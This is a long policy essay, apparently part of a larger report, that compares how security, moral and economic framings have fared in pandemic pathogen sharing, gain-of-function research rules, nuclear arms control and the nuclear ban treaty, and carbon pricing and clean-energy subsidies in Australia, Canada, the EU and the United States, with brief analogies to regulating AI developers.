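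WHO's members resolved the dispute over influenza in 2011 with an arrangement based on fairness. Companies that use the sample-sharing network pay towards preparedness and promise to supply some vaccines, drugs or other help in a pandemic. Repeated appeals to everyone's safety had not been enough to secure Indonesia's cooperation without an offer of something in return. The 2011 rules cover only pandemic influenza. When governments adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, they left the terms for sharing other pathogens to a separate annex. The United States, which was leaving WHO, has pursued its own deals. Drafts reported in late 2025 linked health aid to the sharing of samples, and Cullinan describes secret terms and disputes with partner countries during the first year.

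Secrecy can also damage a response at home. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the White House had ordered health officials to classify top-level coronavirus meetings, which excluded experts without security clearance. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden. Militants there already distrusted polio vaccinators, and some later cited the ruse as a reason to attack them.

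In *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, Selgelid and Enemark discuss limiting the harm by reserving the security label for fast-spreading pathogens. This would make emergency powers rarer and keep the label forceful. They point out that it would also exclude HIV, which spreads slowly but has killed tens of millions of people.

### Rules for risky pathogen research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen's properties, sometimes in ways that make it more dangerous. Supporters say it helps scientists anticipate outbreaks, while critics fear that an accident or theft could start one. The US government issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and paused funding for some of this work from October 2014 to December 2017.

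In May 2025 Trump suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than a year. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and aims to define the research "posing the greatest risk to our Nation's security". It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life sciences research in countries of concern. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier policies centred on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one depends on the possible consequences of the research.

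Scientists and their institutions must first check their own projects. A single independent body will then review any that might fall under the ban. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the new system is ready. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the suspension covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

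Even some supporters of strict oversight dislike the policy's wording. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology argued that a ban would weaken the country's defences against disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its strategy chief said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Supporters and opponents of the ban are both making security arguments. The policy also provides for faster review of research that is "critical to national security", so security is a reason both for the ban and for relaxing its procedures.

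The ban applies only to research with federal funding, and the government acknowledges that it would need a new statute to stop all such work in private laboratories. A similar rule for AI would not cover most leading developers, because private investors fund their models.

The history of these rules gives little support to the idea that a security frame makes policy durable. Four policies in 12 years gave way to a fifth, which the next president can also replace. By contrast, the 2002 bioterrorism law requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government, and that requirement is still in force. Both kinds of rule had a security justification, but only the registration requirement was set by statute. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering, which began as a laboratory safety measure, have lasted even longer, for nearly 50 years, without a foreign enemy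 to justify them. NIH proposed replacing them with a broader biosafety policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

### Climate change as a "threat multiplier"

Supporters of climate policy tried a milder version of the security frame. In 2007 a panel of retired American generals and admirals, convened by the research organisation CNA, called climate change a "threat multiplier". They meant that droughts, floods and migration would make existing conflicts worse.

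The label changed defence planning. The Pentagon adopted it in a 2014 strategy review, and in 2016 it ordered military planners to take climate change into account. In 2017 the Republican-controlled House voted to keep a requirement for a report on climate risks to military bases, with 46 Republicans joining the Democrats. But most of this work protected bases and operations from the weather. It didn't commit the country to cutting emissions, which many of the same Republicans opposed.

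Calling climate change a security threat achieved less at the UN. The Security Council first debated climate change in April 2007, at Britain's request. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. Twelve of the 15 members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, arguing that the subject belonged in the UN's climate negotiations, where all countries take part.

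The American changes were easy to reverse. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked the 2021 order that had put climate change at the centre of US foreign and security policy. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to remove climate goals from its programmes, and the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual list of threats. The defence strategy published in January 2026 did not mention it. Hegseth still let officials assess how the weather affects military operations, so some of the practical work could continue under another name.

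## Nuclear weapons as a security problem and as a moral wrong

Nuclear weapons allow a more direct comparison of security and moral arguments than disease does, because people have made both kinds of argument about them for more than seventy years. The security argument is that states are safer if few governments have the weapons and rivals limit their numbers. The moral argument is that it is wrong to use a weapon that burns and poisons whole cities, and perhaps wrong to own one. The comparison is imperfect because governments making the security argument have mostly wanted limits, while many campaigners making the moral argument have wanted abolition, which is much harder to achieve.

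### Limits that suited both sides

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire the weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear plants. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

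A government can sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for security reasons alone, because giving up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do the same. About 190 states have joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The United States also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by promising to defend many of its allies and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to abandon their weapons programmes. Checking that states comply also requires inspectors to have access to nuclear sites. In 2026 the IAEA said it had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran said that war had made inspections impossible, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

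The Americans and Soviets also limited their own arsenals. In 1972 they capped missile launchers and restricted missile defences, because each side would want more missiles if the other could shoot them down. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missile, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. The treaties account for only part of the fall. The cold war also ended, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

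New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 after President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. People with strong moral convictions against nuclear weapons would find such a bargain hard to accept.

Security arguments also gave governments reasons to leave these agreements. The United States withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in 2002 to defend itself against countries such as North Korea. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

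### After New START

New START, the last legal cap on the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, but much of it had already stopped working. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits.

Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did too. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington showed no interest and wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. There was still no new treaty by September, when the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia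 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

Either country could now expand its deployed force fairly quickly by "uploading", or putting stored warheads back on missiles that have room for them. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026), the Russian ambassador Gennady Gatilov said in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to do this, but was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads. Without inspections, each side has to rely on its own intelligence to tell whether the other is uploading, and has a reason to prepare for the worst.

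In November 2026 Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reaffirmed in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The statement sets no limits on nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan had used the same words in 1982 to answer American protesters.

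### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

The first mass campaign against nuclear weapons grew out of an American test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

Scientists also found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and children's teeth. The body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The moral argument was similar to the later one about second-hand smoke, since a child who drank contaminated milk had not consented to the risk.

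This pressure was not enough to stop testing permanently. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain paused their tests in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a security reason to reduce tensions.

Kennedy used both moral and security arguments for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963. In a televised address on 26 July, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones and said that the treaty could slow the spread of nuclear weapons and strengthen American security. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

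The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three original parties have kept to it for more than sixty years, even when relations were much worse than in 1963. France and China did not sign, but France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980. The treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,030 tests after signing, nearly all of them underground. Campaigners had concentrated on milk contaminated by fallout, a concern that governments could address while continuing to develop weapons, and their movement shrank once the danger was less visible.

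### The Freeze and Ronald Reagan

The next large American campaign began in 1980, when the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued for this Nuclear Freeze partly on security grounds, because she thought the two arsenals were roughly equal and each country could verify a complete halt. Churches added moral arguments, and in 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence only as a temporary step towards disarmament.

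Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but later that month voted to release money for testing the MX, a new nuclear missile. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Many voters liked the policy, but evidently not strongly enough for it to decide their vote for president.

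The superpowers never adopted the Freeze, but Reagan later signed the INF Treaty, and historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to that. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), credits protest with pushing Reagan towards disarmament. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also found that public pressure helped bring the administration into negotiations. The timing of Reagan's proposals fits these accounts. In November 1981, weeks after huge protests in Europe, he proposed that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles there. In April 1982 he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you", and the following month he proposed talks on long-range weapons.

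Other historians think Reagan would have changed course without the Freeze movement. Paul Lettow (2005) argues that he had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the movement existed. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), dates the change in his Soviet policy to around the turn of 1984. She emphasises his alarm at a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders may have mistaken for preparations for war, a briefing on American war plans and *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas.

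The movement probably had more influence on when Reagan negotiated and how he spoke than on what he signed. Public protest was fading when Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the INF Treaty would not have happened without his concessions. But the movement may have affected the treaty's terms indirectly. Some of the officials behind the 1981 proposal expected the Soviet Union to refuse it, so the proposal was partly a way to answer protesters. When Gorbachev accepted similar terms six years later, the United States could hardly reject them, having proposed them itself.

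### From humanitarian conferences to a ban

By 2010 many countries without nuclear weapons thought the five recognised powers had broken their side of the NPT bargain. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what the weapons do to people. Doctors and Red Cross officials explained that no health service could cope with a nuclear explosion in a city. This humanitarian initiative followed the approach used for the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which willing governments had negotiated without waiting for the largest military powers.

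The result was the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It bans making, testing, owning, using or threatening to use these weapons, and requires its members to help victims. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, but no state with nuclear weapons has signed or joined it. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and another 25 signatories, according to Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*.

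Physicians still make the medical case. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist and co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, addressed the treaty's first review conference on 3 December 2026 (IPPNW, 2026). But supporters increasingly combine the medical case with a security argument. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer", allAfrica (2026) reported. The conference's final declaration called them an "acute and fundamental threat to the security of every state", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Governments agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, Arete News reported.

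| Agreement | Main argument | Who accepted it | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Both | More than 120 states, but not France or China | Moved its parties' tests underground | Still in force |
| NPT, 1968 | Security | About 190 states | Barred all but five members from having the bomb | Still in force; North Korea left |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both | The United States and the Soviet Union | Destroyed 2,692 missiles | The United States left in 2019 |
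| New START, 2010 | Security | The United States and Russia | Capped deployed strategic weapons | Expired in 2026 |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | Moral | 75 states without nuclear weapons | Banned possession and use among its parties | In force; no weapons dismantled |

Treaties between two rivals have depended most on relations between them, while the two oldest agreements in the table have many members and no expiry date. Having many members and no expiry date seems to matter more than whether the argument for a treaty is about security or morality, since the NPT and New START both had a security justification. The prohibition treaty is also likely to last, but so far only countries without nuclear weapons have joined it.

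### Is there a nuclear taboo?

Moral campaigns may have restrained governments without a treaty. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains this partly by a "nuclear taboo", a widely shared belief that using the weapons first is wrong. According to E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025), she argues that this inhibition interacts with deterrence but cannot be reduced to it.

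Tannenwald's evidence comes mostly from records of American decisions. In March 1953, while the United States was fighting in Korea, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. Both men wanted more freedom to use the weapons, so they had no reason to invent a moral obstacle. But officials also worried about provoking Soviet retaliation, offending allies and wasting a small stockpile on poor targets. Historians can more easily show that moral concerns entered the discussion than that the United States would have used the weapons without those concerns.

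Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested Americans' attitudes to using nuclear weapons in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did, which suggests that many participants did not hold an unconditional taboo against nuclear use. Those who opposed a nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow.

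Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a harsher scenario. Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the war that followed had reached a stalemate. The United States could march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to make Iran surrender. The researchers varied the weapon and the number of civilians it would kill:

| Attack on Mashhad | Civilians killed | Preferred it to the invasion |
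|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

In each nuclear version, about 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike, which is evidence against the hope that public opinion would stop a president. But with the same number of deaths, people were about 11 points less willing to use a nuclear weapon than conventional bombs. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes a more recent experiment, which also found that the type of weapon mattered when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Participants preferred strikes with fewer civilian casualties even if they were less likely to succeed.

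Critics say such scenarios are too artificial. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that they leave out real political stakes, and ran their own experiment around Trump's statements on nuclear weapons in the 2016 election campaign. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal, whereas the imaginary military chiefs in the Iran study did not. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did any target in the American and Indian experiments that Lawfare describes, where between 37 and 54 percent of participants supported nuclear use.

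These objections are a good reason not to read the percentages as forecasts. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which used variations of the Iran scenario, found no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, because responses varied so much with context and the person. But the experiments undermine the idea that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable. They are weaker evidence against Tannenwald, whose claim is largely about leaders. A president who has read the war plans and expects to answer for millions of deaths may feel a restraint that a survey respondent does not.

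Arguments can shift these attitudes, though moral ones seem to do so less than warnings about the consequences. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) tested messages against nuclear use alongside arguments for it. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects than the warning that an American strike could encourage others to use the bomb against the United States or its allies. That warning remained effective after people read the opposing case. This security argument for restraint was also opponents' main reason for rejecting nuclear use in the 2013 study.

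### How security arguments weaken support for a ban

Official arguments can also turn people against the prohibition treaty. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans about joining it. In the control group, which saw no argument against the treaty, about 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining. The other participants each saw one of four negative messages. Three gave the US government's reasons for opposing the treaty, and the fourth described the views of a social group.

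Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and found no errors that changed the conclusions. The government's security argument, that the country needed its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers, reduced support by 17 percentage points, and an argument that the treaty had weak enforcement and verification reduced it by 19. The group cue reduced support by about 10 points, and a claim that the treaty would undermine the NPT reduced it by about 8. The margins of error were about 9 points either way, so the security and enforcement arguments were about equally effective.

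The security argument would therefore have turned a clear majority for joining into a roughly even split. None of the messages had much effect on people's broader opposition to nuclear weapons. Many Americans seem to think the weapons are bad but can still be persuaded that a particular ban is unsafe or would not work. The experiment did not include replies from the treaty's supporters, so its effects are probably larger than those of a real debate.

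The security argument was most effective among Republicans and the enforcement argument among Democrats. Daarstad and colleagues also found that the security argument reduced women's support by 28 points and men's by 8, but they looked for differences between the sexes only afterwards, so this finding should be retested before anyone relies on it.

### Can a ban affect countries that reject it?

The prohibition treaty has not eliminated any warheads, which is the obvious objection to it. A treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, and every nuclear-armed state stayed out of this one, as did the NATO countries that rely on American weapons for protection. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake. New Paradigms Forum's *Law, Morality, and The Bomb* argues that campaigners failed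 to show that existing law banned the weapons, so they tried to create new law.

Supporters reply that the treaty works by stigma. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) examined this possibility soon after the treaty was adopted. If enough countries treat the weapons as illegitimate, governments that keep them have to defend doing so to their own voters and allies. Banks and pension funds may also decide to avoid companies that make them. In January 2018 the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its investments in nuclear weapons producers, saying that they no longer fitted its policy because society had changed. The Netherlands has not joined the treaty, so this was at least the kind of effect campaigners hoped to see in countries outside it.

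There is little sign that this has slowed the arms race. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, estimated that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, 11 percent more than the year before. Governments pay for these programmes from taxes, so a contractor can keep its main customer even if some shareholders sell their shares.

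Stigma may take decades to work, and World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* argues for the treaty while acknowledging that even Tannenwald has asked whether the taboo is vanishing. The landmine treaty, on which campaigners modelled their approach, is also a warning. It influenced some countries that never joined, and for years it looked secure. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Russia's neighbours feel less safe, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

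## Economic frames and the record of climate policy

Supporters of climate policy have made moral and military arguments, but their case to legislatures has mostly been economic. Economists have told governments for decades that a price on carbon dioxide is the cheapest way to cut emissions. Australia introduced such a price and later dropped it, as did Canada, at least for consumers. The European Union has kept one since 2005. The United States chose subsidies, and Congress repealed many of them within three years.

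### Four arguments and the replies to them

Advocates use at least four economic arguments, and each gives opponents a different reply.

| Argument | What supporters say | Usual counter-frame |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided damage | Cutting emissions costs less than floods, droughts and lost harvests | The damage is distant and uncertain, and other countries get most of the benefit |
| Correcting a market failure | Polluters should pay for the harm they cause, and a price finds the cheapest cuts | It is a tax |
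| Jobs and growth | Clean industries will employ people here | Subsidies waste public money, and coal and oil workers will lose their jobs |
| Household bills | Families will pay less for energy, or get back more than they pay | Prices have gone up |

The market-failure argument is the least familiar outside economics. A power company that burns coal harms people who never bought its electricity, and it has no financial reason to stop unless someone charges it for the harm. Suppose a government wants to cut two tonnes of emissions, and factory A can cut a tonne for $20 and factory B for $80. A rule that makes each factory cut one tonne costs $100 in total. If the government instead charges $50 a tonne, A cuts both tonnes for $40 and B pays the charge.

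Many people dislike the idea that a company can pay to go on polluting. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Respondents were more likely to support a policy if they believed that it would cut emissions, that it would not hurt poor households and that their own household would not lose. Some respondents watched a video about climate damage in their country, which made them more willing to donate money or sign a petition but hardly changed their views on policy. A video explaining how three policies worked, and who would gain or lose, increased support. Arguing that a policy would prevent climate damage may have little effect on support because most people already accept that argument.

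Stokes and Warshaw (2017), in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support*, tested the other arguments on 2,500 Americans. Participants read about a bill requiring their state to get some of its electricity from renewable sources, with randomly chosen details:

| Information about the bill | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Adds $10 a month to household energy costs | −13 points |
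| Adds $2 a month | −6 points |
| Creates no jobs | −3 points |
| Creates many jobs | +7 points |
| Reduces harmful air pollution | +7 points |
| Most Republican state legislators support it | +5.5 points |
| Helps to address climate change | No clear effect |

A promise of many jobs would therefore barely make up for $2 on the monthly bill. But the $10 is part of the policy however advocates frame it, and talking about jobs does not remove it.

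### Australia's carbon price

Australian Labor first made a moral case. In 2007 its leader, Kevin Rudd, called climate change "the great moral challenge of our generation". As prime minister he proposed an emissions trading scheme, which the Senate rejected in December 2009. The five Greens senators voted against it because they thought it too weak. Two opposition senators broke with their party to support it, so the Greens' votes would have been enough to pass it. Rudd shelved the scheme the following April.

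Julia Gillard, who succeeded Kevin Rudd as Australia's prime minister, promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. In February 2011 she announced a carbon price, and Labor's poll ratings fell sharply (Beaumont, 2014, *Carbon Tax Repeal Unlikely to Be a Winner for Coalition*). From July 2012 about 500 large polluters paid A$23 a tonne. The government used much of the revenue to cut income tax and raise benefits. The Treasury expected the average household to pay A$9.90 a week more and to receive A$10.10 a week in compensation.

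The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, called the scheme a carbon tax. His former chief of staff, Peta Credlin, later admitted it had never been one, as SBS's *Carbon tax just brutal politics* reports. The label turned an argument about the environment into one about household budgets. Critics also blamed the carbon price for almost every rise in electricity bills, although successive reports found it contributed little, according to Eco-Business' *Obituary*.

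Abbott won the 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014, but left the compensation in place. "No-one's personal tax will go up", he told parliament, in a speech quoted by The Conversation. Households that had gained from the tax cuts therefore had no financial reason to defend the carbon price. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that lends to clean-energy projects, also survived, because the Senate refused to abolish it.

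Abbott had advantages besides framing. Mining companies and Rupert Murdoch's newspapers also campaigned against the carbon price, according to the Star Tribune's *Why Australia repealed its carbon tax*, and Gillard had broken a promise. The price might have been repealed even under a different name.

### Canada's charge and its rebate

Citizens' Climate Lobby Canada's *LASER TALK* blamed the design of the Australian scheme and argued that it might have been more popular if all the revenue had gone back to households. Canada came close to testing this from April 2019, when the federal government began charging for the carbon in fuel in provinces without a comparable system. The charge rose from C$20 a tonne in 2019 to C$80 in 2024. About 90 percent of the money went back to households in payments that did not depend on how much fuel they used, so a family that burned less than average usually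 came out ahead.

The charge survived two elections and a Supreme Court case. Then inflation rose after the pandemic, and the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised to "axe the tax", a slogan Abbott had used in 2013. In October 2023 the government exempted home heating oil for three years. The exemption mostly helped the Atlantic provinces, which made it harder to argue that the charge treated everyone alike. Mark Carney, a former central banker, became prime minister in March 2025 and cut the charge to zero from 1 April.

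People saw the cost much more clearly than the benefit. In Re.Climate's *Beyond Price Tags*, the researcher Louise Comeau points out that drivers paid at the pump every week and found the rebate in a bank statement months later. Aaron Hoyle adds that the government focused too narrowly on household finances. People also judged fairness by how the policy would affect rural communities, poor households and future generations.

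Advertising the rebate would probably not have been enough to win support for the charge. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that Canadians underestimated the rebate, but Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that support fell when the researchers told people the true amount, especially among Conservative voters. The same information had only a very small effect in Switzerland, which also pays a rebate. By then many Canadians' views of the charge depended on their party, and a correct figure from the charge's supporters did not change that.

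Canada has a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which Carney kept. Parliament created it in the same Act as the consumer charge and for much the same economic reasons. Comparing the two prices gives better evidence about design than comparing countries, because the government, the law and the economic theory were the same. The two prices differed in who saw the cost. In Hoyle's August 2024 survey, a requirement to sell zero-emission cars met about as much opposition as the consumer carbon price, even though it was not a tax. The four less visible policies all had more supporters than opponents.

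The moral argument that the biggest polluters should pay also supports the industrial carbon price, so the comparison doesn't entirely rule out the effect of framing. AI testing rules resemble the industrial price more than the fuel charge, because a few large developers would pay most of the direct cost.

### Europe's emissions market

The European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992 but could not get the unanimous agreement of EU governments that taxes require. It turned to emissions trading, which governments could adopt as environmental policy by a qualified majority. The EU sets a cap on emissions from power stations and heavy industry, issues permits up to that amount and lets companies trade them, so a company that can cut emissions cheaply can sell its spare permits to one that cannot.

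The EU's carbon market began in 2005 and worked badly for years. Governments gave companies too many free permits, and the recession after 2008 reduced demand for them. In 2013 a permit cost less than €5. That April the European Parliament narrowly rejected a plan to hold some permits back, but approved a revised version in July. A permanent reserve began to absorb surplus permits in 2019, and the price briefly passed €100 in February 2023. Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that the market had cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, even though prices were low.

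The EU Emissions Trading System has lasted in good part because of its institutions. A new government in one country cannot repeal it, national treasuries receive most of the money from permit auctions, and most voters never see a permit price. Heavy industry got many permits free, which weakened its incentive to cut emissions but also its opposition to the system.

The EU has agreed to create a second carbon market for heating and road fuel, where households will notice the cost. In late 2025, governments and the European Parliament agreed to delay its start from 2027 to 2028.

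Rhodes and Bell (2025), in *Here's How to Win Support for Climate Action*, advise governments to rely on policies that most people would support but don't know about. In their survey of Britain and Australia, people who knew about carbon pricing were more likely to oppose it. This advice may help pass a law, but a policy that nobody notices has few defenders if a well-organised industry attacks it.

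### Investing in opponents' districts

The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, was designed to avoid the political problems of a carbon price. It gave companies and households tax credits for building wind and solar farms, making batteries and buying electric cars. Its name appealed to worries about household bills, but its supporters mostly talked about jobs. No Republican in Congress voted for it.

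The designers of Biden's climate law deliberately relied on policy feedback, hoping that Republicans would protect the law once their constituents benefited from it. Bharat Ramamurti, who worked on it in the White House, said they had wanted to create "the maximum political constituency" (Olorunnipa, *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*).

Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy*, counted $421 billion of private clean-energy investment announced between August 2022 and September 2024. Republican districts were due to get $327 billion of it, or 78 percent. These were companies' plans rather than federal spending, and some of the projects would have gone ahead without the Act. Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, compared fossil-fuel areas that qualified for larger credits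 with similar areas that did not. The larger credits seemed to raise renewable investment by 33 percent, but by only 11 percent after he excluded projects that companies had already planned.

In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. Fourteen of them had already signed a letter defending the credits. The Republican majority was so small that a few of these members could have blocked the bill.

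### How the members voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the Inflation Reduction Act's energy tax credits. In May, 14 of them repeated their support in a joint statement. A week later the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that cancelled or phased out most of the credits. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 13 of the 14 voted for the bill, and the other missed the vote but had intended to support it. Buddy Carter of Georgia voted yes even though his district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the law.

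The Senate passed an amended version by 51 votes to 50, and the House approved it on 3 July by 218 to 214. Two House Republicans voted no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania (Hutzler and Peller, 2025, *The 2 House Republicans who voted no on Trump's sweeping domestic policy*). Massie objected to the deficit. Fitzpatrick, the only one of the 32 to vote no, objected mainly to Medicaid cuts, and Mihan and Fankhauser had recorded no clean-energy investment in his district. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, whose district had attracted $12.8 billion, more than any other Republican's, voted for the bill.

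As a prediction about votes, the theory failed almost completely. It did somewhat better on the bill's contents. Some Republicans worked privately to soften the cuts, and senators removed a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects hours before their vote. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) sets out what happened to each credit:

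| Credit for | What Congress did | Projected effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended it for purchases after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion |
| Home solar panels and energy-saving equipment | Ended it after December 2025 | Saves $99 billion |
| New clean power plants | Set early deadlines for wind and solar; kept full credits for other types that start construction before 2033 | Saves $152 billion |
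| Clean-energy manufacturing | Kept it with tighter limits | Saves $49 billion, about half its cost |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with limits on foreign involvement | No change |
| Capturing carbon | Raised payments for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion more |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029, with other changes | Costs $26 billion more |

The savings run to 2033 or 2034, depending on the credit. Wind and solar projects that started construction before 2025 can still claim the older credits.

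The manufacturing credit, which supported many of the factories in Republican districts, did better than the consumer credits. Unlike Social Security recipients, who are paid every month, the nearly 488,000 people who had claimed the credit for a new electric car in 2023 already had their money and would lose nothing from repeal. The credits that survived best helped nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture, which had support from utilities, farmers or oil companies that Republicans already listened to. Existing alliances seem to have mattered more than where the new money went.

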